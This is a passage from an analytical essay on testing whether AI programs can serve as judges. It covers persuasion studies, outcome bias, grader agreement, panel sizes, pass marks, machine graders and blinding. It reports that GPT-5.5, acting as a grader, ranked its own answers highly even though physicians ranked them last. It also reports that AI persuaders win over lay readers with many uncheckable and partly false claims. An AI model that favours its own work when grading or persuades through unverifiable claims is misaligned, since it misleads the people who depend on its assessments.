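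Language models have become better persuaders since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several AI models and several kinds of people could change minds in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for cash prizes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate study, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a chat with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence,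 and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The participants were people who take online surveys for pay. No judges took part and nobody read a legal opinion, so the study is evidence about lay graders and didn't directly test whether retired judges resist persuasion better. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

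Hackenburg and colleagues explain the AI models' advantage over human debaters by the number of factual claims they made, which should worry anyone planning a lay panel. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to the debaters' message length and writing speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the participant thought the partner had lied or made things up. An AI judge could similarly win over lay graders with an opinion full of precedents and figures that they can't check.

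Each participant in the chats heard from only one persuader, whereas a grader in a certification test also reads the losing side's brief, which may expose a false claim. Organisers can reduce the risk further by limiting the length of every opinion and by having a lawyer check the citations and attach a list of errors before lay graders see anything. They could also ask the graders again some months later. When the researchers re-surveyed their participants five to ten months after the chats, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a grader still thinks an opinion is right after half a year, her judgment probably rests on more than its persuasive style.

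Even with these measures, lay graders are badly placed to judge whether an opinion is right in law. They can judge two things that lawyers easily overlook: whether the losing side could tell from the opinion why it lost, and whether the judge answered its main argument. Under this arrangement the program would have to satisfy the professional graders on the law and the lay panel on the explanation, and a high mark on one could not make up for a low mark on the other.

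### When litigants mark the result

Litigants with money at stake are especially prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by how the decider reached it. In an online experiment described in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions that redistributed money, yet they rated the decisions that humans made more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness.

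Suppose a housing court asks every tenant whether the opinion in her case persuaded her, and 80 percent of winners but only 30 percent of losers say yes (these figures are invented). A judge who finds for tenants in 60 cases out of 100 gets 48 yeses from winners and 12 from losers, or 60 in all. A judge who writes equally good opinions but finds for tenants in 30 cases gets 24 and 21, or 45. The 15-point difference comes entirely from who won. In the imagined test of the van dispute, the program beat the human judges by 61 to 58. With a bias of this size, finding for tenants in six more cases out of 100 would produce that margin.

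The average can even favour the worse writer. Suppose a program persuades more of the winners than a human judge does, and more of the losers too, but finds for tenants less often:

| | Human judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tenant wins | 60% | 30% |
| Winning tenants who approve | 80% | 90% |
| Losing tenants who approve | 30% | 40% |
| All tenants who approve | 60% | 55% |

The program does better with both groups and still comes out five points behind.

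Asking landlords as well would solve this if everyone answered. Every case has one winner and one loser, so a judge with the human's approval rates would score 55 whichever side he favoured, and the program would score 65. But tenants who have just lost their homes may be hard to find, while landlords have staff to fill in forms. If only half the losers reply, the human judge's score rises from 55 to 63, though his opinions are the same.

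A more direct fix is to compare losers with losers. In the table this puts the program ahead, 40 to 30. But the two groups of losers differ. A judge who finds for tenants in most cases rejects only the weakest claims, and the tenants who bring those claims may half expect to lose. A stricter judge also rejects good arguments, and the people who made them have more reason to feel wronged. To remove this difference, organisers can give the program and the human judge the same cases and keep only those that both decide against the same party. A losing tenant then reads the two opinions unlabelled and says which explains her defeat better. Since she loses in both, she can't prefer one for ruling in her favour. But the method discards every case on which the program and the human disagree, so it cannot show which of them got those cases right.

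Another fix is to question litigants before they know the result. Ruiz could receive only the part of each opinion that sets out the facts and the arguments, and say whether it states her case fairly. The elegant opinion that omits her email would fail this test, because she is the reader most likely to notice the omission. But a judge, human or machine, could learn to summarise the loser's arguments generously and then ignore them in the reasoning. Organisers would also need to ask her, after she has read the rest, whether the opinion answered those arguments.

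Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having John lose in every story. That makes their comparison between human and algorithm clean, but leaves unknown whether people mind an algorithm deciding their case when they win.

### Groups that grade before any dispute

Volokh also proposes a way for litigants to evaluate AI arbitrators collectively and in advance. A consumer-rights group and a business group would agree on a set of test cases and on the correct result, or range of acceptable results, for each. If the program reaches those results, or others that both groups find acceptable on balance, both would approve it. He thinks this would make AI arbitration easier to accept for consumers, businesses and the judges who review arbitration agreements. He adds that AI arbitrators would be easier to check for bias than human ones, whom people often suspect of favouring the companies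 that use them repeatedly.

This removes much of the outcome bias, because no particular consumer has yet lost a case. Each group still wants its own side to win, but has to settle on results that the other can accept. Unlike in the Henry Test, the groups check only the results, not whether the opinions are persuasive. A program could therefore pass with poor explanations, and the buyer of the smudged camera might get the agreed result without learning why he lost. A lay panel could grade the opinions in the same test cases to cover this.

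Volokh's scheme resembles what Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, calls the consensus path, in which everyone concerned accepts that the machine is more accurate than the human. Hasday finds no such machine in the law, and takes his example from baseball, where an electronic system calls balls and strikes. Human umpires get about 8 percent of these calls wrong, and even opponents of the system admit that it is more accurate.

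But baseball also shows how much a consensus can leave unsettled. Under the written rule, a pitch that clips the edge of the strike zone is a strike, but human umpires usually call some of these pitches balls, as players and fans expect. Someone has to choose between the written rule and the umpires' practice before anyone can judge whether the machine is right. Consumer disputes involve many such choices. Volokh accepts that the two groups might not agree on the proper results, and says they should then ask only whether the program is at least as good as a human judge or jury. That standard is easier to meet, but groups that disagree about the right results may also disagree about how often human judges reach them.

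The words "on balance" also create a risk. Suppose the groups test twenty disputes, and the program's rulings favor consumers on refunds but go against them on late fees. The consumer group might approve it because consumers do better overall. People charged late fees would then be worse off so that people seeking refunds could gain, without having agreed to the exchange. Approving each class of dispute separately would prevent this but make agreement harder to reach.

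In some cities a tenants' union could take the consumer group's role, but many tenants belong to no union, so its approval would bind people who never chose it. The union would need a mandate from tenants in general, perhaps through a vote open to all of them, and money to hire lawyers who can examine the program. Above all, it would need the power to refuse. In arbitration, a business has a reason to want the consumer group's approval, because customers and courts may otherwise resist the program. A housing court has no such reason, since eviction cases arrive whether or not tenants approve. Unless a statute requires human judges to keep hearing evictions until the union agrees, the court can install the program over its objections.

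Criminal defendants are a much harder case, and Volokh expects the public to accept AI arbitration long before it will make defendants accept an AI judge. Defendants have no association, and few people would join one in advance, because few expect to be charged with a crime. Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, know the cases best. But they carry heavy caseloads, and a program that clears cases quickly might suit them better than it suits their clients. They also could not properly bargain as the consumer group does, because a defender who accepted harsh sentences for burglary in exchange for lenient ones for drug offences would be giving away one client's freedom to help another. The prosecutor works for the government, which would probably also buy the program.

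A panel drawn by lot, like a jury, is the closest substitute for the missing association. Any member could be charged with a crime one day, but most will think this unlikely and may rate a harsh program too generously. Organisers could therefore reserve some seats for people who have stood trial, both acquitted and convicted, and publish their ratings alongside those of the other members.

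## How many evaluators, how far they agree, and the pass mark

A panel's verdict is reliable only if another panel of similar people, grading other disputes of the same kind, would probably have reached the same one. That depends on how much the graders agree, how many graders and disputes the test includes, and where the organisers set the pass mark.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often two evaluators marking the same opinions reach the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who both say yes most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of opinions on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

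κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Suppose a retired judge and a professor each mark the same 100 opinions:

| | Professor says yes | Professor says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge says no | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 opinions, so p_o is 0.70. Each says yes 60 percent of the time. If they marked at random at that rate, both would say yes to 36 opinions and both would say no to 16, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Their 70 percent agreement is therefore little more than a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

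Kappa compares two graders at a time, and critics cited in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) object that it handles missing marks and some kinds of scale poorly. Researchers with larger panels often use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it is interpreted much like kappa. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.67, and stricter ones look for at least 0.8.

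Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), people who marked the same chatbot answers agreed 82.7 percent of the time, but their alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.478.

### How far legal experts agree

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council mark the same 15 bar-exam answers. Each examiner had the question, the official marking regulation and a model answer. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36. On the contested answers, two examiners broadly shared one reading and the third held another.

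*BenGER* (2026) found a similar spread when reviewers marked German legal answers blind. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average, a gap of several grade points. Yet the reliability of the reviewers' pooled marks was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The group's average was fairly stable even though any one reviewer's mark was a poor guide, which is the main argument for having a panel.

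Lawyers agreed far more closely in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), with an alpha of 0.87. They used a rubric that divided each case into issues, and marked each issue separately. Graders seem to agree more when somebody has already decided what a good answer contains. Volokh's question, whether an opinion has persuaded the grader, doesn't specify this, so I expect agreement among his graders to be closer to that of the Thai examiners, who at least had a model answer.

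A rubric for the van dispute could give credit for quoting Ruiz's email and describing the leading case correctly, but whoever wrote it would then decide much of the result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, avoided rubrics for this reason and cited research that direct comparison of two answers is more accurate in expert fields. They asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of AI answers to medical questions. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74 to 77 percent of the time, even though the researchers counted marks one step apart on a five-point scale as agreement. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated, and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

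Agreement can be low even among good graders, because a formalist and a realist may read the same opinion carefully and disagree about what judges are for.

Courts' own figures show less disagreement, but they don't come from judges deciding independently. A judge on a panel knows what her colleagues think, and a judge hearing an appeal starts from the ruling below. Hasday cites research that US federal appeals judges dissented in only 2.6 percent of cases between 1990 and 2007. In China, appeal courts changed about 10 to 11 percent of the judgments they reviewed from 2021 to 2023, according to *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Hasday also points to evidence that the political affiliation of American appeals judges helps predict their decisions even in cases that don't look political, so the low dissent rate hides real differences, and graders who mark alone would show more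 of them.

### What a majority adds

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large panels, his Jury Theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If each member decides independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each grader is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time with eleven graders and about 98 percent with 101.

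The theorem also implies that adding graders makes the majority less accurate when each grader is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because a polished style misleads most of them, a majority vote of 11 graders is right about 25 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

Hasday applies the theorem to a robot judge that predicts how each qualified judge in a court would rule and then issues the majority's decision. He lists four preconditions: a choice between two outcomes, a defined set of equally qualified judges, independent decisions, and an equal chance of each judge getting the case. A grading panel can easily use yes-or-no questions, but making its evaluators' decisions independent is much harder.

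Graders can fail to be independent without ever speaking to each other. If they all learned cancellation clauses from the same few textbooks, an opinion that repeats a textbook mistake will get past most of them. Suppose each grader is right 75 percent of the time in seven disputes out of ten, but only 25 percent of the time in the other three, where the profession shares a blind spot. Each grader is right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority of eleven is right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if their errors were independent, and adding more graders with the same training can't raise that 69 percent above 70.

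Hasday recommends ideologically mixed panels of judges because their members are less likely to make the same mistakes. He also prefers small panels, since members of a large one may rely on others to do the work. This is easier to control when graders mark alone, because organisers can check for careless marking. Feng and colleagues, for example, discarded 18 ratings that physicians had submitted in under ten seconds.

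The theorem assumes that one answer is right, and Volokh chose persuasion as his measure because lawyers often can't agree on which answer that is. Hasday mentions the option of calling an answer less accurate when most judges would have given a different one. A large panel then estimates what the whole profession would say. That estimate is useful, but it includes the profession's blind spots.

### Ten graders and ten cases

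Volokh's placeholder figures are ten graders and ten disputes, which give 100 marks on the program. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each grader compares the program's opinion on each dispute with one human judge's opinion and picks the more persuasive. The program's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and a program exactly as persuasive as the judges has a true win rate of 50 percent.

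If the 100 marks were independent, a measured win rate of 50 percent would carry an error of about 10 points either way. They aren't, because ten graders reading the same two opinions see the same strengths and mistakes. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between marks on the same case. With k cases and m graders on each, the marks are worth

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 100 marks are worth 100/3.7, or about 27. The error is then 1.96 × √(0.25/27), or about 19 points either way, so a measured win rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31 to 69. A lead of 61 yeses to 58, like the program's in the imagined van test, would tell a court almost nothing.

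The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured it in a contest between an AI judge and human ones. But it is close to the agreement among the Thai examiners and the American physicians, and for yes-or-no marks a kappa of 0.3 amounts to a correlation of about 0.3. This has an odd consequence. The more closely graders agree, the less each additional grader adds. Extra cases don't have this problem, as the following designs show:

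| Design | Marks | Worth in independent marks | Error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 graders, 10 cases | 100 | 27 | 19 points |
| 100 graders, 10 cases | 1,000 | 33 | 17 points |
| 10 graders, 100 cases | 1,000 | 270 | 6 points |

The number of cases needed depends on which mistakes the organisers want to avoid. Suppose they want a program that truly equals the judges to pass 80 percent of the time, and a program whose true win rate is only 40 percent to pass no more than 5 percent of the time. They need (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10², or about 155 independent marks. That takes about 58 cases and 580 marks with ten graders per case, or 83 cases but only 249 marks with three. Below 47 cases, no number of graders is enough, so any money for more marking is better spent on more cases first.

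The calculation leaves out several things, most seriously the graders' own leanings. If the same three people mark all 83 cases and one of them reads contracts narrowly, that habit affects a third of the marks however many cases the test includes. Suppose one grader's marks on different cases have a correlation of just 0.05. Even with unlimited cases, a panel of three would leave an error of about 13 points, a panel of ten about 7, and a panel of thirty about 4. The organisers could recruit thirty graders and assign three to each case, so each person marks eight or nine. Feng and colleagues, who faced the same problem with their physicians, calculated their margins of error by treating the questions as the random sample, then checked the results by treating the physicians as the sample.

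The calculation also assumes that the human opinions come from a fair mix of judges. A program compared with the same weak judge 83 times will look better than it is. Each additional case needs a human opinion for comparison, and getting that opinion may cost more than marking the case. The calculation also assumes that the cases are drawn at random from the docket and that the program gets only one attempt. It counts a thin argument and a ruinous misreading equally, as one lost comparison each.

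### Majority, supermajority and veto

The voting rule, which Volokh leaves open, makes a large difference to the result. Suppose eleven independent graders each cast one overall vote, and each votes to pass a good program 60 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time. Stricter rules then have these effects:

| Votes needed | Good program passes | Bad program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 75% | 25% |
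| 8 of 11 | 30% | 3% |
| All 11 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

A supermajority keeps out most bad programs, but it also rejects most good ones. That may be the right choice when a wrong certificate would send people to prison and human judges can carry on in the meantime. Requiring unanimity would certify almost no programs, because any one grader could block a program, including a lawyer who fears for the profession.

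Overall votes lose information, since a grader who slightly prefers the program counts the same as one who found it better in every dispute. Organisers can instead pool the individual comparisons and set a pass mark for the win rate. With 58 cases and ten graders on each, or 83 cases and three graders on each, the program has to win about 47 percent of comparisons to meet the standard above. A program can pass while losing slightly more often than it wins because, in a test of that size, a 47 percent win rate is good evidence that its true rate is above 40 percent. With ten cases and ten graders, the same standard would require a win rate of about 56 percent, which a program equal to the judges would reach only about 27 percent of the time.

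Volokh's rule, that the program must do at least as well as the average human, avoids that harshness by requiring less proof. In a test with ten graders and ten cases, it would pass a program with a true win rate of 40 percent about one time in seven. A program equal to the judges would pass about half the time.

The ten-point margin is a policy choice that statistics can't settle. A legislature might accept ten points for disputes over late deliveries but require five for evictions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of marks needed, so a five-point margin requires about 330 cases, each marked by three graders.

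A veto makes more sense when it is tied to a type of fault than to a person. Poland uses one in the exam for its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. To pass, candidates must write a judgment that scores at least 50 points out of 100 and contains no "cardinal errors". Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three language models in the 2025 exam. The examining committee found fundamental mistakes in all three judgments, including citations of nonexistent provisions, and would have disqualified them whatever their scores.

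In a test of an AI judge, a rule like this would catch a ruinous opinion that doesn't show up in the win rate. But the rule becomes harsher as the test grows. If a program makes a cardinal error in one opinion out of a hundred, it has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one in ten cases and a 57 percent chance in 83. Human judges with the same error rate would fail just as often. In a fairer version, graders would flag cardinal errors in every opinion without knowing who wrote it, a second person would confirm each error, and the program would fail if its error rate was clearly higher than the human judges'.

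Hasday thinks appeals judges rule most accurately when they decide by majority vote but feel informal pressure to be unanimous, because their rulings then end up near the panel's average view. That may suit judges who have to agree on one precedent, but graders don't have to agree, and pressure to do so would make their marks less independent. Organisers should therefore collect every mark before the graders discuss anything.

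### Can machine graders stretch the panel?

If the test needs scores of cases, a language model could do some of the marking. It costs little, can mark thousands of opinions overnight, and can do fairly well where the right answer is already on file. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a machine grader and human raters use the official answers to judge whether GPT-4o had answered legal questions correctly. They agreed 88.3 percent of the time, which works out at a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two human raters. The machine was stricter. Of all the answers, it rejected 10.8 percent that people had accepted, and accepted only 0.9 percent that people had rejected.

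GPT-4o was far too generous in grading the Polish exam. Karp and colleagues gave it the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same three papers that the committee marked.

| Author of the paper | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o gave similar marks for style and language. They differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every paper zero and GPT-4o gave every paper 28 points out of 30. The committee members admitted that the papers had looked legally sound to them too until they read more closely. The test covered only three papers on one case, and newer models may mark better. The committee also marked the papers after the official exam had ended, so its members probably knew that machines had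 written them. Even so, GPT-4o put the worst paper within five points of the best, so its marks are no help in deciding which program should be a judge.

Yang and colleagues got better results when they used DeepSeek-V3.2 to mark machine-written appeal judgments and had four legal experts check 50 of them. Kappa was 0.452 on whether the appeal should succeed. For the quality scores, rank correlations ran from 0.453 for the handling of facts to 0.770 for whether the ruling matched the real one. A kappa of 0.452 is only moderate by the usual convention, though Yang and colleagues call the agreement substantial. They also don't report how far the four experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much better a machine could have done.

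Machine graders are weaker at grading text that machines wrote. In *BenGER*, the machine grader's average mark was almost identical to the blind reviewers' average. But when researchers compared GPT-5.4-mini's marks with one expert's, it was a good enough substitute for a human grader on answers by people, and not on answers by language models. For the correctness of the result, its correlation with human marks fell from 0.76 on people's answers to 0.62 on language models' answers. This matters for certification because a certification test asks graders to compare writing by people with writing by language models.

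The 2026 clinical study shows a more direct conflict of interest. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' task of comparing answers from all three models and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians had ranked them last on every quality. The average correlation between its rankings and the physicians' was −0.200, compared with 0.467 for Gemini and 0.267 for Claude. Still, the three models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

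OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Both facts weaken the finding that its own product was best. They matter less for the finding that GPT-5.5 favoured its own work, but with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes a correlation a great deal. An organiser should still never let a model judge a contest in which it or a closely related model is competing.

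A panel of several machines does not reliably solve this, because it runs into Condorcet's independence problem. When Feng and colleagues combined the models into a jury, its correlation with the physicians was −0.067, worse than that of Gemini or Claude alone. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four machines ranked other models' work on magistrate-level legal tasks almost identically, scoring 0.984 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper treats this as a sign that they were responding to real differences in quality, but shared habits could produce the same figure.

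The Thai results suggest that shared habits are at least part of the explanation. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77 on the 15 answers, twice the human figure. But 22 of the 26 models tested marked the contested answers in or near the band that two of the examiners had used, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. A court that chose its machine grader by how well it matched a human panel would probably get one that silently drops the minority view.

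Calibration can improve a machine grader, but it can take many expert judgments. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested machine graders on reviews of scientific literature. The correlation with experts was about 0.47 for existing methods and about 0.78 for a grader that the researchers had calibrated on roughly 3,000 expert judgments. Those 3,000 judgments are about twelve times the 249 marks that the three-grader design needs, so calibration would be worthwhile only if courts reused the grader for many tests.

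The organisers can reduce human marking by combining it with machine marking. The machine marks a large set of cases and people mark a random sample of them. The organisers compare the two sets of marks on the sample and use the difference to correct the machine's overall average, so overly generous machine marks do little harm. If r is the correlation between machine and human marks, and there are plenty of machine-marked cases, people need to mark only about 1 − r² times as many cases as they would without the machine. If r were somewhere between 0.45 and 0.77, like the correlations in *AppellateGen*, people would need to mark between about 66 and 34 cases instead of 83. The organisers would have to measure r on comparisons between machine-written and human opinions, where it is likely to be lower, and they would still need a human opinion for every case the machine marks.

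## Hiding which opinions a machine wrote

Every certification test compares human opinions with the program's, and the comparison is fair only if graders mark both by the same standard. Blinding protects that standard by hiding from graders any fact about an opinion's author that could sway their marks. Drug trials also use blinding. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* explains that patients and the people assessing them should ideally not know who received the drug, because that knowledge can change how patients feel and how assessors score them. Most trials never measure whether the blinding worked.

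Volokh asks only that graders not know which contestant is the computer. A careful organiser would hide four things:

- Whether a person or a program wrote the opinion.
- Which judge wrote a human opinion, and in which court. Names would let in the bias against women and minority judges that has appeared in lawyers' ratings.
- Which company built the program. A grader may use that company's software at work, or have read about its lawsuits.
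- How other graders have marked the opinion. Otherwise one grader's confident guess about authorship could spread through the panel.

Local details in the human opinions can reveal which opinion the program wrote. Suppose opinion D in the van dispute cites a practice rule that only one county follows. A grader who recognises the county also knows that a human wrote D. If she can place most of the ten human opinions this way, she can work out which one is the program's. Whoever keeps the list matching labels to authors should not hand out the packets or answer graders' questions, since a careless remark could reveal an author.

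### What a machine label does to a mark

The most direct evidence that graders need blinding comes from Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*. They wrote two one-page acknowledgements of debt, both valid under Czech law, and asked 75 lawyers and law students to score them from 1 to 5. Each participant saw one document labelled AI-generated and the other labelled human-crafted, though no AI had written either. Half the participants saw the labels the other way round.

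The documents averaged 4.69 for correctness under the human label and 4.21 under the AI label. Of the 75 participants, 35 rated the document with the human label more correct, 7 rated the one with the AI label more correct, and 33 scored them equally. The gap was about twice as large among students as among lawyers, but the groups were too small to show that this difference was real.

The effect may be smaller for a panel of judges. Participants saw the two labels side by side, which invites a comparison, and they answered in early 2024, when fewer lawyers had worked with these tools. But the AI label lowered the scores for correctness even though the participants who commented on the legal requirements all said the documents met them. In the legal-advice experiments, naming the source removed ChatGPT's lead over the lawyers among members of the public. An effect much smaller than either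 of these could erase the program's lead of 61 to 58 in the van example.

Removing the labels that show who wrote each opinion does not make a machine grader any more impartial, because it reacts to the prose itself. The uncalibrated grader that Zhao and colleagues tested scored human drafts far below GPT-5.2's, although experts had ranked the human drafts first.

### Blind review of human judges

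Courts rarely evaluate even their own judges blind. *Innovating Judicial Performance Evaluations* (Vinceti, 2024) reports that some courts survey lawyers, colleagues and staff who know the judge's work, and that in France the head of the court interviews each judge. Both methods are open to bias because the evaluator knows whom she is evaluating. Other courts measure how quickly a judge finishes cases or how often a higher court reverses her, but a reversal rate cannot distinguish a brilliant decision from a mediocre one if the higher court upholds both. In Italy more than 99 percent of judges receive the same mark, "positive". Promotions there have sometimes seemed to depend on which judges' association a candidate belonged to, and a scandal in 2019 exposed the associations' struggle over appointments.

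Vinceti suggests borrowing double-blind review from academic journals, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's identity. He quotes an earlier Hungarian proposal to send anonymised decisions and case files to respected judges at other regional courts. He would also consider scholars and practising lawyers as reviewers. He warns that organisers must disguise the parties and the general context too, or a reviewer will recognise the judge from the case.

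He offers this as an idea to develop and reports no trial of it. The main difficulty is that legal decisions often depend on context. If a dispute depends on a town having only one hospital, deleting the town changes the case. The Henry Test avoids some of this trouble because all eleven contestants decide the same dispute, so its facts don't identify any of them. Graders may still recognise a real past case and remember who decided it.

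Blind review of human judges would also help to certify machines. A program would have to beat the average judge's score, which nobody has measured. Blind review would tell organisers roughly what that average is and how widely judges vary, and they could recruit graders who have practice marking anonymous opinions.

### What gives a machine away

Findings differ on how well readers recognise machine prose. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that AI opinions can be hard to distinguish from human ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies with similar findings. In one, eight spine surgeons could not tell which application statements AI had written. In others, 45 mental health clinicians could not distinguish AI advice from experts' advice, and 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI-written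 academic excerpts and 64 percent of human ones.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found almost the opposite among people who often use chatbots for writing. They hired nine people to judge whether short non-fiction articles were written by a human or an AI. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance, though they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. A majority vote among the five frequent users was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. Asking the model to paraphrase or to sound more human did not fool the majority, although one of the five missed every article from the version meant to sound most human.

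Experienced readers noticed stock words such as "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where a model varies the verb. Inexperienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine. Human judges' opinions are full of both, so a grader who seldom uses chatbots might mistake them for a machine's.

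Russell and colleagues tested articles of under 1,000 words written by models from 2024. Newer models may write less recognisably, but a judicial opinion is usually longer and offers more clues. A grader also sees the program's style in every dispute she marks, so she may learn to recognise it even if she could not identify it from a single opinion. Giving each grader only eight or nine of the 83 cases, as in the thirty-grader design, reduces that risk.

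Schneiders and colleagues asked 110 members of the public whether a lawyer or ChatGPT-4o had written each piece of legal advice. The participants did better than chance, even though the researchers had deleted openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of ChatGPT's answers.

A legal mistake can reveal which opinion a machine wrote. In one question, a man asked about his father's ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT adopted that name and described an offence under it. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that Act prohibits. This difference could help a reader identify the machine, but it also affects the quality of the advice. An organiser who corrected the citations to hide the author would also hide a fault that graders ought to mark down.

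### Templates, length limits and rewriting

Layout is the easiest clue to remove, because organisers can give every contestant the same headings, typeface and citation format. This mainly disadvantages the human judges. A program can follow any template, but a judge who would have opened her opinion with Ruiz's email, because the case depends on it, may have to put it further down under a heading for undisputed facts. A template that sets only the typeface and citation format does less harm, because judges can still choose the order of their arguments.

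Length needs controlling both to hide which opinions a machine wrote and because readers give longer documents higher scores. Harasta and colleagues wrote two debt documents, one of about 200 words and the other of about 250. Both met the legal requirements, but the longer one scored 4.67 for correctness and the shorter 4.24. That difference was nearly as large as the effect of a human label. When the longer document carried the AI label and the shorter one the human label, the two effects roughly cancelled, with the longer scoring 4.44 and the shorter 4.5.

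A strict word limit would keep length from revealing which opinions a machine wrote, but it would constrain judges who need more room for a hard case and stop graders from seeing whether a contestant knows how much explanation a dispute deserves. It is better to let the human judges write at their natural length and make the program match it. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach. According to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract-law students might ask, and the researchers adjusted the AI's answers to the length and structure of the human ones. The professors then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and flagged 3.5 percent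 of the AI's answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12 percent of their peers' answers.

Matching had not removed every difference in style, but an abstract reproduced in Reason's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* reports that the AI won more often than its measurable features of wording and sentence structure would predict. The rest of its lead may come from better legal analysis, or from some appeal that the researchers' measures did not capture. Answers to students' questions are also much shorter than judicial opinions and do not decide anyone's case.

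If the program writes to a set length and template in the test so that its opinions match the human ones, the court must give it the same instructions after certification. Otherwise the panel will have approved a kind of opinion that litigants never receive.

The most thorough method is to have a clerk rewrite all eleven opinions in one house style, which would even out the tone and remove stock phrases. But the clerk could also make the reasoning better by clarifying a muddled paragraph, or worse by dropping a qualification. A language model could do the rewriting cheaply, but every opinion would then sound like a machine's, and the model might repair gaps in the argument without anyone noticing. Rewriting would also undermine the lay panel's grading, because the panel judges whether the losing party could understand the explanation, which depends on the author's wording. Judging by Russell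 and colleagues' experiments with paraphrasing, experienced readers might recognise the machine anyway.

Schneiders and colleagues edited the lawyers' opinions only by cutting passages that repeated the facts of the question, and had legal experts confirm that the cuts had not changed the meaning. A certification test could adopt the same rule and publish every cut afterwards. Organisers could test whether heavier editing matters by giving some graders the original opinions and others the edited ones, then comparing the program's win rate in the two groups.

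### Asking graders to guess

Organisers can check the blinding by asking graders who they think wrote each opinion, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways of turning such guesses into a number. The one that suits a certification test best is Bang's index, which takes the share of correct guesses and subtracts the share of wrong ones:

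index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

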